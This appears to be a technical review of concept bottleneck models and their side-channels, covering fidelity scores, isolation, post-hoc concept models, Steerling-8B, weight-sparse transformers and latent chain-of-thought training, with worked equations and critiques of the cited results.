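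$$\widehat{\mathrm{SIS}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[y_i=\bar y_i]$$

Here $y_i$ is the answer in default mode and $\bar y_i$ the answer in bottleneck mode. The score measures fidelity, meaning how often the two modes give the same answer, so it also limits how much their accuracy can differ. If default mode is 85% accurate and the score is 95%, switching off the side-channel changes 5% of the answers, so bottleneck mode must be between 80% and 90% accurate.

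Bottleneck mode can score high without using the concepts. If default mode predicts "young" for 80% of faces, a bottleneck mode that predicts "young" for every face scores 80%. The score also doesn't reflect changes in confidence, such as a probability that falls from 0.95 to 0.55. Developers who plan to drop the side-channel should therefore measure accuracy and calibration in bottleneck mode too.

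Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality to estimate how far the score on a test set may be from the true one:

$$P\left(|\widehat{\mathrm{SIS}}-\mathrm{SIS}|\ge\epsilon\right)\le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

The printed 95% confidence interval for a score of 60% on 1,000 examples, 58% to 62%, is too narrow. Setting the right-hand side of the inequality to 0.05 gives $\epsilon=\sqrt{\ln 40/2000}\approx 0.043$, so the interval should be about 55.7% to 64.3%. With 1,000 examples, the inequality guarantees ±2 points with only about 10% confidence. Guaranteeing ±2 points with 95% confidence would take about 4,600 examples.

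The same comparison can serve as a training loss:

$$L = L(\text{default},\text{label})+\alpha\,L(\text{concepts},\text{concept labels})+\beta\,D(\text{default},\text{bottleneck})$$

$D$ is an agreement loss, such as a symmetric KL divergence, between two modes of one model. Bottleneck mode has no label loss of its own, so it learns the answers through this penalty and the parameters it shares with default mode. A large $\beta$ reduces accuracy in default mode if the modes can't be made to agree otherwise.

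*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) estimates a different quantity, the share of a model's predictive power that comes through the concepts. Debot and Marra object that a model can use its concepts heavily and still depend on the side-channel for many answers. They object similarly to the "completeness score" that Havasi and colleagues proposed in 2022. This score is high if the concepts contain everything the side-channel contributes. If a linear layer puts all its weight on one side-channel value that depends only on the concepts, the completeness score is perfect, but a person inspecting the layer sees only a weight on an unnamed number.

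*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) trains a new linear classifier on a model's concept scores and subtracts its accuracy from the model's own. A positive difference, called a "bypass gap", is meant to show that the model uses information from outside those scores. But an ordinary concept bottleneck model also had a gap of 3.61 points in one test. If that model had no path around its concepts, the gap must come from the new classifier being weaker than the original one. A gap of a few points is therefore weak evidence of a bypass, and switching off the side-channel is a more direct test.

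### Why a linear layer can need the side-channel

Debot and Marra give an example in which the concepts determine the answer, but a linear layer can't compute it from them. There are two yes-or-no concepts, and the answer is their exclusive or (XOR), which is yes when exactly one of them is true.

| $c_1$ | $c_2$ | Answer | $z_1$: only $c_1$ true | $z_2$: only $c_2$ true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 |
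| 1 | 0 | yes | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 0 | 0 |

A linear layer computes $w_1c_1+w_2c_2+b$ and outputs yes if the result is positive. The first row requires $b<0$. The two middle rows require $w_1+b>0$ and $w_2+b>0$, which add up to $w_1+w_2+2b>0$. Since $b$ is negative, $w_1+w_2+b$ must also be positive, so the layer wrongly outputs yes in the last row.

The side-channel can fix this by computing $z_1$ and $z_2$. The layer then adds them and answers yes if the sum is above 0.5. Every answer is correct, but the answers depend entirely on the side-channel. If the four cases are equally common, bottleneck mode replaces $z_1$ and $z_2$ with their averages of 0.25. The sum is then 0.5 for every input, so the model always gives the same answer and is right half the time.

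This side-channel adds no information that the concepts lack, only a combination of them that the linear layer can't compute. Developers could instead add "exactly one of the two" to the list of concepts, or replace the linear layer with a small tree, which can represent XOR in two steps. A neural network on top of the concepts would also work, but then a person could no longer follow the step from concepts to answer. Debot and Marra call a model representation-interpretable if its answers depend only on concepts, and functionally interpretable if a person can follow the function that produces the answers. A linear layer with a side-channel may be only functionally interpretable, while a neural network on the concepts is only representation-interpretable.

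### Results on digits and faces

Debot and Marra tested this on MNIST-Addition, where the input is two pictures of handwritten digits and the answer is their sum. The concepts are the identities of the two digits, which are enough to determine the sum. Models that used a neural network on top of the concepts still relied on the side-channel when trained for accuracy alone. With the penalty, they were accurate without relying on it. Models that used a linear function of the concepts were either accurate but wholly dependent on the side-channel, or independent of it but very inaccurate.

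The linear models fail here for the same reason as with XOR. Their output layer treats each possible sum as a separate yes-or-no question. If each digit is 0 or 1, the answer to "is the sum 1?" is yes only when exactly one digit is 1.

A different output rule would avoid the problem. For digits $d_1$ and $d_2$, a linear layer could give each possible sum $s$ the score

$$2s(d_1+d_2)-s^2$$

and answer with the highest-scoring sum. For 3 and 4, the sums 6, 7 and 8 score 48, 49 and 48, so the answer is 7. The score is linear in the concepts, because $d_1+d_2$ is a weighted sum of the digit labels. The linear models therefore needed the side-channel because of how they turned scores into answers, and changing that would be simpler than adding an opaque network.

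In one model, the side-channel chooses which learned logic rule to apply. These rules can in principle express addition, but surprisingly, training didn't find suitable ones. Debot and Marra then gave the model rules from a decision tree trained on the true concepts and answers, and let it learn three more. Its accuracy and SIS both became nearly perfect, which showed that the obstacle had been the search for rules rather than the form of the model.

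Debot and Marra also used CelebA, a dataset of 200,000 photographs of celebrities with labelled attributes such as blond hair. The models had to predict "male", "young" and "attractive", using the remaining attributes as concepts, which are not sufficient to determine those answers. Models trained for accuracy alone again scored low on independence. The penalty let developers choose how much accuracy to give up for a higher score.

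With a linear layer on the concepts and the side-channel, the most accurate penalised model reached 84.75% accuracy, compared with 84.94% without the penalty. Many of the unpenalised model's largest weights for "young" were on unnamed side-channel values, whereas the penalised model's largest weights were on recognisable concepts such as grey hair.

Debot and Marra picked both models for their accuracy, so the difference of 0.19 points is the loss under the useful penalty that reduces accuracy least. A score near 100% may require a larger loss. The weights are also hard to compare, because the concepts are 0 or 1 while the side-channel's values can be any size, so a small weight on a large value can still determine the answer.

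The penalty raised the score more than two alternatives did. One was dropout, which sets the whole side-channel to zero in some training batches so that the model learns to predict without it. The other trained the concept part on its own label loss and used the side-channel to add what was missing. This raised the score only slightly, since training the concept part to predict the label by itself does not stop the side-channel from changing many of its predictions.

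### Training a sum and then dropping one part

A small regression shows why a component that works well as part of a sum can predict badly on its own. Let $y=x_1+x_2$, where $x_1$ stands for the concepts and $x_2$ for the side-channel. Both variables have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Fitting $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ to $y$ gives $w_1=w_2=1$ and no error. Dropping $x_2$ leaves the prediction $x_1$, which differs from $y$ by $x_2$, so the mean squared error is 1.00.

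A model trained on $x_1$ alone finds a different weight:

$$w_1=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_1,y)}{\mathrm{Var}(x_1)}=1+0.8=1.8$$

Because $x_1$ and $x_2$ tend to rise together, a model trained on $x_1$ alone can use it to predict much of $x_2$, which leaves an error of $1-0.8^2=0.36$. The concepts contain the same information in both cases, but joint training gives them a weight that is right only when $x_2$ is present. For any correlation $\rho$, the error after dropping $x_2$ is 1 and the error of the model trained alone is $1-\rho^2$, so the two errors are equal only if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncorrelated.

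In this example, developers could refit $w_1$ after dropping $x_2$. But in a deep network, the side-channel may also have affected how the model learned the concept scores, and refitting the last layer would not undo that.

The side-channel can also slow down the concept part's training. When both weights are 0, the gradient of half the squared error on $w_1$ is −1.8. If $x_2$ is easier to learn and its weight has already reached 1.8, its best value when used alone, the gradient on $w_1$ is only −0.36, a fifth as large. Barbiero and colleagues describe the same problem in their apple example. If texture predicts "apple" more easily than roundness and size do, the side-channel quickly fits the labels, and the concept part stops learning.

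### Isolation

Barbiero and colleagues call a model isolated if switching off the side-channel commutes with training, which means that the order of the two makes no difference:

$$g_0(u^t(f))=u^t(g_0(f))\qquad\text{for every } t\ge 0$$

Here $f$ is the untrained model, $u^t$ means training it for $t$ steps, and $g_0$ means switching off the side-channel. The left side is the model trained with the side-channel, which is then switched off, and the right side is the model trained without it. In the regression, the weight is 1 on the left side and 1.8 on the right, so ordinary joint training fails the test.

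They satisfy the condition with two losses. The interpretable part $F$ trains on its own label loss, and the side-channel $r$ trains to correct $F$'s prediction:

$$L = L\big(F(c(x)),\,y\big) + L\big(\mathrm{sg}[F(c(x))]+r(x),\,y\big)$$

The stop-gradient, $\mathrm{sg}$, keeps the second loss from changing $F$. In the regression, $w_1$ goes to 1.8, and $x_2$ then fits the residual. The table compares this with the other ways of training the same sum. Dropout sets $x_2$ to zero in half the batches, and the penalty adds the mean squared difference between the two modes to the loss.

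| Training | Weight on $x_1$ | Weight on $x_2$ | Error with $x_2$ | Error without $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One loss for the sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Dropout | 1.59 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Penalty | 1.59 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Isolated | 1.80 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.36 |

Isolation gives the best result without $x_2$ but the worst with it. The error with $x_2$ is 0.23 because the side-channel receives only $x_2$, while the missing part of the answer is $x_2-0.8x_1$. A side-channel that received both variables could compute this exactly and bring the error to zero. An isolated side-channel therefore needs the whole input, including the information already in the concepts.

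The dropout row also helps explain a result that *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* calls surprising. With incomplete concepts, its model stayed as accurate as an opaque network even when dropout switched off the side-channel almost all the time. As the dropout rate in the regression approaches 100%, the weight on $x_2$ approaches 0.36, not zero, because the few batches that keep the side-channel still train it. Heavy dropout prepares the concept part to work alone, but the full model still uses the side-channel.

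As with two heads, this stop-gradient is not enough if $r$ and the concepts share a trainable backbone, so developers also have to either freeze the backbone, block $r$'s gradient at the features or give $r$ its own network. Even then, the side-channel can still affect the interpretable part's updates if training uses global-norm clipping, a common safeguard that shrinks all gradients when their combined norm is too large.

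### Consistency and corrected concepts

An isolated side-channel may stay on at inference, so Barbiero and colleagues add a second condition, consistency. Correcting a concept should change the logits of the full model and the interpretable part by the same amount. If setting roundness to 0 lowers the interpretable part's logit by 0.5, it should lower the full model's by 0.5 too.

A plain sum meets this condition automatically, because $r$ depends on the input and the correction changes only the concepts. But it doesn't guarantee that the answer changes. If $r$ contributes 2.0 and the concepts contribute −0.5, the same correction lowers the total from 1.5 to 1.0, and the model still answers "apple".

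Marcou and colleagues want the opposite behaviour, in which correcting a concept also changes the side-channel. Their model treats the logits of the concepts and of the side-channel's values as jointly Gaussian. A correction then moves the side-channel's expected logits from $\mu_r$ to

$$\mu_r+\Sigma_{rc}\,\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\,(z_c'-\mu_c)$$

where $\mu_c$ and $z_c'$ are the concept logits before and after the correction, $\Sigma_{cc}$ holds the variances and covariances of the concepts, and $\Sigma_{rc}$ holds their covariances with the side-channel. If one concept has variance 1 and a covariance of 0.6 with a side-channel value, raising its logit by 3 raises that value's expected logit by 1.8.

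The better behaviour depends on why a person changes the concept. A user who asks how the model would grade the same x-ray without a bone spur wants everything else to stay fixed, as Barbiero and colleagues require. A radiologist who corrects a mistake is giving the model new information about the image. If a misleading shadow caused the mistake and also affected the side-channel, the side-channel's output should change too.

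Marcou and colleagues also train the model to answer correctly when all its concepts have been set to their true values. This extra loss seems to matter more than the Gaussian. With 20 side-channel values, corrections improved accuracy on the reduced bird set even without the loss. With 500 values and no extra loss, accuracy barely moved however many concepts they corrected, even though the model still used the Gaussian. With the loss, accuracy responded strongly to corrections at both sizes. One reason the Gaussian may do little, they suggest, is that a correction reaches the side-channel only through the covariance within a single image. That covariance can be almost zero even when concepts and side-channel values vary together from one image to another.

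Debot and Marra found that their penalty also made models respond more to corrections, but they warn that this doesn't prove the models are independent of the side-channel. A model can improve whenever someone corrects a concept and still get much of its answer from the side-channel. Marcou and colleagues always keep the side-channel running when they train with their extra loss, so the loss doesn't prepare the concept part to work alone.

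### Post-hoc concept models

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, achieve isolation by training the parts in sequence. They start from a finished classifier and freeze its backbone. For each concept, such as stripes, they collect 50 pairs of images with and without it and fit a linear boundary between the two groups in the backbone's feature space. The direction perpendicular to the boundary becomes the concept's vector $v_i$. The score of an image with features $h$ is

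$$c_i=\frac{h\cdot v_i}{\|v_i\|^2}$$

The images used to find the vectors can come from a different dataset, so the training images need no concept labels. A linear layer with few non-zero weights then learns to predict the answer from the scores. Yuksekgonul and colleagues freeze this layer as well, then fit a linear side-channel that predicts the concept part's errors from the backbone's features. Because this last step doesn't change the concept part, dropping the side-channel restores the earlier model exactly.

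| Dataset | Original network | Concepts only | Concepts and side-channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (accuracy) | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (accuracy) | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
| CUB birds (accuracy) | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| HAM10000 skin lesions (AUC) | 96.3% | 94.7% | 96.2% |
| ISIC skin lesions (AUC) | 82.1% | 73.6% | 80.1% |

The concepts alone perform comparably to the original network on the bird dataset and on HAM10000, where eight concepts are nearly enough. But they lose 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ISIC, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe performance as comparable on every dataset except CIFAR-100.

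They also report that the side-channel changes answers mostly when the concept part has low confidence, and that the changes correct mistakes. This is reassuring about the full model, but the changes can still be frequent. On CIFAR-100, the side-channel raises accuracy by 16 points, so it must change at least 16% of the answers. The SIS is therefore at most 84%, even though isolation holds perfectly.

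A larger set of concepts reduced the need for the side-channel. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, can turn a written description into a concept vector without example images. With 527 such concepts instead of 170 labelled ones, accuracy on CIFAR-100 using concepts alone rose from 52.0% to 60.0%, and the side-channel added 9 percentage points instead of 16.

Higher accuracy doesn't show that the new concepts match their names. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) found that random concept vectors can give competitive accuracy. They also prove that if the backbone's features vary in only $m$ independent directions, $m$ or more random concept scores are almost always enough to reconstruct the features exactly. The layer on top can then rebuild the original opaque classifier from scores with meaningless names. Dropping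 the side-channel would then remove nothing important, because the concept scores already carry the same information.

Schmalwasser and colleagues trace unfaithful concepts to two common shortcuts. First, developers may learn a concept from images that look different from those in the actual task, so the concept vector points in the wrong direction for that task. Second, they may use a model that handles both images and text to supply the labels. Its consistent labelling errors can't cancel out the way random ones can. If it always applies the labels "sky" and "clouds" together, the concept model learns to confuse them.

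Barbiero and colleagues found such errors even for a simple concept. They showed three models pictures of a digit in increasingly strong red and tested whether each could rank them. All three deviated considerably from the correct order, and two could change their answer when the same pictures swapped sides. The researchers then corrected one model's ranking by comparing its internal features with those of example pictures in known order, so the features contained the right information even though the model's answers were wrong.

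*Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* (2023) also trains an opaque part on what an interpretable part does not explain, but uses different parts for different inputs. It starts from an opaque classifier and trains an interpretable expert for the inputs that concepts can explain. A new opaque network then learns the difference between the old classifier and the expert, mainly on the inputs that the expert does not cover. The process repeats with another expert. Dropping the final opaque network would leave some inputs without a suitable expert, whereas dropping a side-channel that is added to the interpretable part's output changes every input's score a little.

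### An isolated side-channel teaches nothing

The isolation condition guarantees that the side-channel can be removed cleanly, because it makes the interpretable part identical to one trained without the side-channel. For the same reason, the side-channel can't have improved the interpretable part. A developer who intends to deploy only the interpretable part could skip training the side-channel and get the same model with less computation.

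In post-hoc concept models, the opaque network helps through the backbone. The concept scores come from features that the original classifier learned, so the layers that compute those features have to stay in the deployed model. The side-channel that developers remove contributed nothing to these layers.

The opaque branches in earlier sections are meant to change what the interpretable branch learns. A2R's whole-review predictor affects which sentences the selector learns to choose, and a distilled tree learns from its teacher's probabilities. Both methods violate isolation on purpose, because an opaque branch that is dropped at inference can only help by changing the interpretable model. Dropping it is still safe because the interpretable branch learns to give a complete answer, whereas in a sum trained with one loss it learns to give only part of one.

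The regression shows that breaking isolation doesn't guarantee a benefit. Training on $x_1$ alone already gives the best possible weight, so no other method in the table can do better without $x_2$. An opaque branch can help only where ordinary training falls short, for instance because a tree's lower nodes get too few examples or a selector gets stuck on the wrong sentence. For concept models, Debot and Marra's penalty is a possible compromise, since it lets default mode train the concept part while limiting how far the two modes can diverge. But their comparisons of accuracy against independence don't show whether bottleneck mode is better than a concept model trained alone.

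Barbiero and colleagues conclude from their design that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people build models. This is true in the limited sense that the combined model can match an opaque network's accuracy while containing an interpretable part that the side-channel has not damaged. But whenever the side-channel changes the answer, the concepts don't fully explain it, and when the side-channel is off, the model is again limited to the information in its concepts.

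## Language models with concept layers or sparse counterparts

A concept model for text relies heavily on its side-channel because a language model chooses each token from thousands of candidates, and a list of named concepts leaves most of that choice open. If a story is about a dog in a park, the concepts "dog" and "outdoors" make "bark" more likely than "invoice", but they don't determine whether the next word is "ran", "the" or "happily".

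### Five small models trained on the same stories

Barbiero and colleagues measured this by training five small models on text based on TinyStories, a set of short stories in simple English. All five have a backbone like GPT-2's, but with only four layers and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. One is an ordinary opaque language model. The other four predict 623 concepts, and a linear layer turns those concepts into scores for the next token. During training, this layer receives the true concept labels instead of the predicted ones, so the next-token loss can't train the concept scores to carry extra information.

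The table compares their perplexity, which is the exponential of the average cross-entropy. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as one choosing evenly among ten tokens.

| Model | Side-channel | Parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | No concept layer | 4.21 million | Lowest |
| Concepts only | None | 4.92 million | More than 10 times the opaque model's |
| Unconstrained | Trains freely alongside the concepts | 9.78 million | Within a small factor of the opaque model's |
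| Steerling-style | Extra losses discourage it from repeating the concepts | 6.07 million | Within a small factor of the opaque model's |
| Isolated | Designed not to affect how the concept part trains | 6.02 million | Lowest of the four concept models |
| Isolated, switched off | Off | | Same range as concepts only |

A tenfold difference is large. If the opaque model typically gives the correct token a probability of 0.2, the concept-only model gives it less than 0.02.

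Barbiero and colleagues write in their abstract that such models match opaque ones, but in their results they report only that side-channels close most of the gap. Their claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of design mostly holds for a model that keeps its side-channel, but not for one that drops it, because basing every prediction on these concepts alone still brings the tenfold rise in perplexity. A longer list of concepts would probably reduce that rise, but a list detailed enough to determine the next word might be too long for anyone to read.

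The concept part is more useful for controlling the full model. Barbiero and colleagues changed concept scores and measured how much the next-token probabilities moved. The unconstrained side-channel absorbed most of the change, leaving about a third of the effect in the concept-only model. The isolated model kept about twice as much, and the effect was the same with the side-channel on or off. Switching on a group of concepts in that model also more than doubled the probability of words associated with the group.

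These results suggest that the isolation was not exact. If it were, switching off the side-channel would leave a model with the same response to edits and the same concept accuracy as the concept-only model. But the isolated model responded only about two thirds as strongly to edits and predicted the concepts slightly better. The side-channel's gradient may have reached the concept part through the shared backbone. The isolated model's extra loss, which encourages consistent responses to edits, could also have changed the concept part. If the gradient is the explanation, the concept part learned something from the side-channel, though not enough to be a usable language model on its own.

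### Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs built a much larger model of this kind, Steerling-8B, described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. It has about 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked tokens. It writes text in blocks of 64 tokens, starting with a fully masked block and filling it in step by step.

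Guide Labs first used language models to build a library of 33,732 concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing", and to label the training text with them. The model's concept layer sits between the backbone and the output layer. For each token, it splits the backbone's features $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

Each concept has a learned vector, and $\hat k$ is the sum of the known concepts' vectors, weighted by how strongly the model detects each one. $\hat u$ is a similar sum over 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever $\hat k$ and $\hat u$ miss. Both $\hat u$ and $\varepsilon$ work as side-channels, since neither has a name that a person could check.

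The output layer is linear, so the logit for any token splits into the same three parts. Suppose the known concepts contribute 0.2 to a token's logit, the unknown concepts 3.0 and the residual 0.4. The known concepts then account for only 0.2 of the total 3.6, and a person can see exactly how much each of them contributed.

The training loss has four terms:

$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{concept}} + \lambda_r L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_i L_{\text{indep}}$$

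The first is the ordinary loss on masked tokens. The second compares the predicted concepts with the labels, which apply to a whole chunk of text instead of single tokens. The model therefore combines its scores $k_t$ for one concept across the chunk's masked tokens:

$$k^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$$

Token scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 combine to 0.64. One high token score is enough to make the combined score high, so the model can learn on its own where in the chunk the concept appears.

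The reconstruction loss $L_{\text{rec}}$ trains $\hat u$ to equal what remains of $h$ after subtracting the vectors of the labelled concepts. If $\hat u$ matches this remainder and the model also predicts the known concepts correctly, the residual is zero. The independence loss $L_{\text{indep}}$ penalises correlation between $\hat k$ and $\hat u$, so that the unknown concepts don't duplicate the known ones. Because of a stop-gradient, these two losses update only the layers that compute $\hat u$.

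Guide Labs also used dropout to limit the residual $\varepsilon$, setting it to zero 10% of the time during the main training run and 30% of the time in a further run of 150 billion tokens. The second run added a loss that penalises correlation between $\varepsilon$ and the known concepts, and restricted each token to its 32 strongest known concepts and 128 strongest unknown ones.

### Everything stays on at inference

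Dropout stops after training, so all three parts contribute to every prediction. Since $\varepsilon$ is defined as the remainder, the parts add up to $h$, and the output layer receives the same features it would get without the concept layer. The concept layer therefore constrains the model only through its effect on training. Editing a concept's score changes the prediction only if $\varepsilon$ stays fixed, because recalculating the remainder would cancel the edit. Guide Labs steers the model by adding a concept's vector to the features in earlier layers, so the rest of the backbone can respond to it.

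Guide Labs considered leaving out the residual, $\varepsilon$, and trained a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters in its backbone, with and without it. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending from four options, accuracy levelled off at about 31% without the residual and 36% with it. Guessing gives 25%, so removing the residual eliminated nearly half of the model's advantage over chance. Guide Labs judged this loss too large and kept the residual. The model without $\varepsilon$ still had its unknown concepts, so the test doesn't show how well the known concepts would do alone.

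"Concept contribution", the main measure of how much the concepts matter, has the same limitation. It is the sum of the absolute contributions of $\hat k$ and $\hat u$, divided by the total for all three parts. It rose from 0.85 after the main run to 0.89 after instruction tuning. In the made-up example above, it would also be 0.89, although the known concepts contribute only 0.2 of the total 3.6.

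Barbiero and colleagues tested Steerling-8B separately and found that its predictions depend almost entirely on about 500 of the known concepts. They left the unknown concepts out of this calculation, so the result shows how concentrated the known concepts' contribution is, but not how much of the whole prediction they explain. The figure of 500 is hard to reconcile with a limit of 32 per token, so they may have tested an earlier version or run the model without the limit. When they kept only the 16 strongest concepts, a number a person could realistically inspect, the model's predictions got worse.

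### What the concept layer costs

To test whether the concept layer hurts performance more at larger scale, Guide Labs trained small diffusion models and ordinary next-token models of several sizes, with and without the layer, and fitted curves to their losses. For the next-token models, ten times as much computing power reduced the loss by about 13% without the concept layer and 15% with it. For the diffusion models, the reductions were about 11% and 15%.

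The penalty shows no sign of growing in these numbers, but its size at 8 billion parameters can't be inferred from them. The concept library has a fixed size, so the concept layer holds about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone, but only about 4% of those in Steerling-8B. Guide Labs points out that this handicaps the smallest concept models and so exaggerates how quickly concept models improve with size.

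The fit also estimates the loss that would remain with unlimited data and parameters. Adding a concept layer to the next-token models lowers this estimate from 1.86 to 1.19. That is hard to believe, because the layer adds no information about the text and so has no obvious way to lower the limit. The uncertainty ranges are wide, and the fit probably can't determine the limit from models this small. It did predict Steerling-8B's loss fairly well, at 2.61 compared with an actual 2.72.

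The table compares the finished model with open models of similar size. The scores are averages over seven tests before instruction tuning and six tests after it.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not reported |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
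| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the other models on average. This is roughly right before instruction tuning, when Steerling-8B is 6 points behind their mean of 58. After tuning, it is 12 points behind their mean of 45, or about a quarter lower. LLaDA, the closest comparison because it is also a diffusion model, leads Steerling-8B by 10 points before tuning and 21 after.

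The concept layer is only one possible cause of this shortfall. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Guide Labs also found mistakes in its own training run, which masked too much of the text in its later stages and included little mathematics or code. The further run partly corrected these problems, raising the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 29.8% to 46.4%. A fair estimate of the concept layer's effect on performance would need an opaque model of the same size trained on the same data.

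It is also unclear whether the concept layer controls the model better than a prompt does. After the main run, roughly a third of the concepts never activated, however strongly Guide Labs added their vectors, so the further run also trained the model to respond to them. Steering then expressed the chosen concept more strongly than describing it in a prompt had, but the text was noticeably worse. An automated judge scored the steered text 1.25 out of 2 for expressing the concept and 1.06 for quality, compared with 0.91 and 1.59 for prompting the earlier version of the model.

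### Sparse models and bridges

Concept layers make only the last step of a language model readable, and the backbone that computes $h$ stays opaque. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the whole network easier to follow. They trained language models on Python code and, after each training step, kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron connects to just a few others.

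They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of internal parts, that could do the task while every other part stayed fixed at its average value. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 0.86. Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense (ordinary) model with a similar loss on general code.

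The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another registers which kind it is, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. A circuit for counting nested brackets averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute this average, and the model did fail on long lists. Dense models of similar ability also failed on them, which suggests that they use a similar method.

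Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Gao and colleagues therefore also tried coupling a sparse model to an existing dense one. The dense model stays fixed while the sparse model trains together with a set of bridges, each linking the two models at the same depth. Each bridge has an encoder $f_i$ that converts the dense model's internal values $h_i^d$ into the sparse model's values $h_i^s$, and a decoder $g_i$ that converts sparse values back into dense ones.

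The sparse model keeps its ordinary language-modelling loss, and three more losses train the coupling. One penalises conversion errors in both directions, using a normalised mean squared error (NMSE):

$$L_{\text{NMSE}} = \sum_i \mathrm{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^d),\,h_i^s\big) + \mathrm{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^s),\,h_i^d\big)$$

The other two use hybrid forward passes, which start in one model and finish in the other. If $S_i$ stands for the rest of the sparse model from depth $i$ onwards, $D_i$ for the rest of the dense model and $y^d$ for the dense model's normal output, they are

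$$L_{d\to s} = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^d,\,S_i(f_i(h_i^d))\big), \qquad L_{s\to d} = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^d,\,D_i(g_i(h_i^s))\big)$$

For example, one pass might run the first three layers of the dense model, convert the result and finish with the last five layers of the sparse model. The output should match the dense model's own prediction. Comparing the two catches errors that the squared error can miss, because a small conversion error may affect exactly the values that later layers depend on. With eight layers, there are 256 ways to mix the two models, so training uses only the mixtures that switch once to keep computation manageable.

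The losses are close to those of ordinary distillation, with a frozen opaque teacher and matching of internal features. But the sparse model takes a lot of compute to run, so dropping the dense model and deploying the sparse one is unattractive. In practice the dense model would stay in use and the sparse one would be used to explain it, so the explanation would be only as accurate as the match between them.

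The evidence for that match is preliminary. In a small sparse model, Gao and colleagues edited the value that represents the type of quotation mark, then used a bridge to apply the same edit to the model's dense partner. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A similar edit on a second task, which depends on whether a line of code begins with "while" or "return", had a weaker effect. The 16-fold reduction in circuit size comes from sparse models trained without a dense partner, so it doesn't show how small the circuits would be in a sparse model that is also trained to imitate one.

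Gao and colleagues don't expect to interpret a whole frontier model this way. They struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and each circuit they studied by hand took a researcher about a day. They suggest building sparse models up to roughly GPT-3's ability, or training bridged models on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception. Barbiero and colleagues write that sparse weights limit how a model computes but don't give its parts any agreed meaning, so a person still has to work out what each neuron represents.

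### Training on readable reasoning, then hiding it

Some developers reverse the roles of the two branches. Language models often solve a problem better if they write out their reasoning first, a practice called chain of thought. Writing the steps is slow, so several methods use them in training and replace them with hidden states at inference. The model feeds its last internal vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a word.

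Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, train one language model on two versions of the same maths problem. In the teacher version, the model learns to write the reasoning and then the answer. In the student version, it produces six hidden vectors and then the answer. The total loss is

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{teacher}} + \beta L_{\text{student}} + \gamma L_{\text{KD}}$$

where the last term compares the two versions at the colon in "The answer is:", just before the model answers:

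$$L_{\text{KD}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M} \big|\,\mathrm{sg}[h^l_{\text{teacher}}] - h^l_{\text{student}}\big|$$

Here $h^l$ is the model's internal vector at layer $l$, and $M$ is the number of layers. By that point, the teacher version has processed all the written steps, so its vectors reflect them. The stop-gradient makes the matching one-way, although both versions use the same weights. Shen and colleagues leave the final step out of the written reasoning because it contains the answer, which the teacher version could otherwise copy.

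Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *SIM-CoT* that hidden reasoning can collapse without closer guidance. They studied Coconut, an earlier method that replaces written steps with hidden vectors one stage at a time. Accuracy generally improved up to four vectors, then fell to 12.5% with five. The vectors had become too similar, and they had lost most of the information about whether to add, subtract or multiply, though they still held the numbers in the problem.

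Their remedy is a second language model, the decoder, which exists only during training. It receives one hidden vector $z_k$ and has to write the matching step $s_k$ of the solution, such as "12 × 3 = 36". The step loss is the decoder's cross-entropy on those words:

$$L_{\text{step}} = -\sum_k \log p_\phi(s_k \mid z_k)$$

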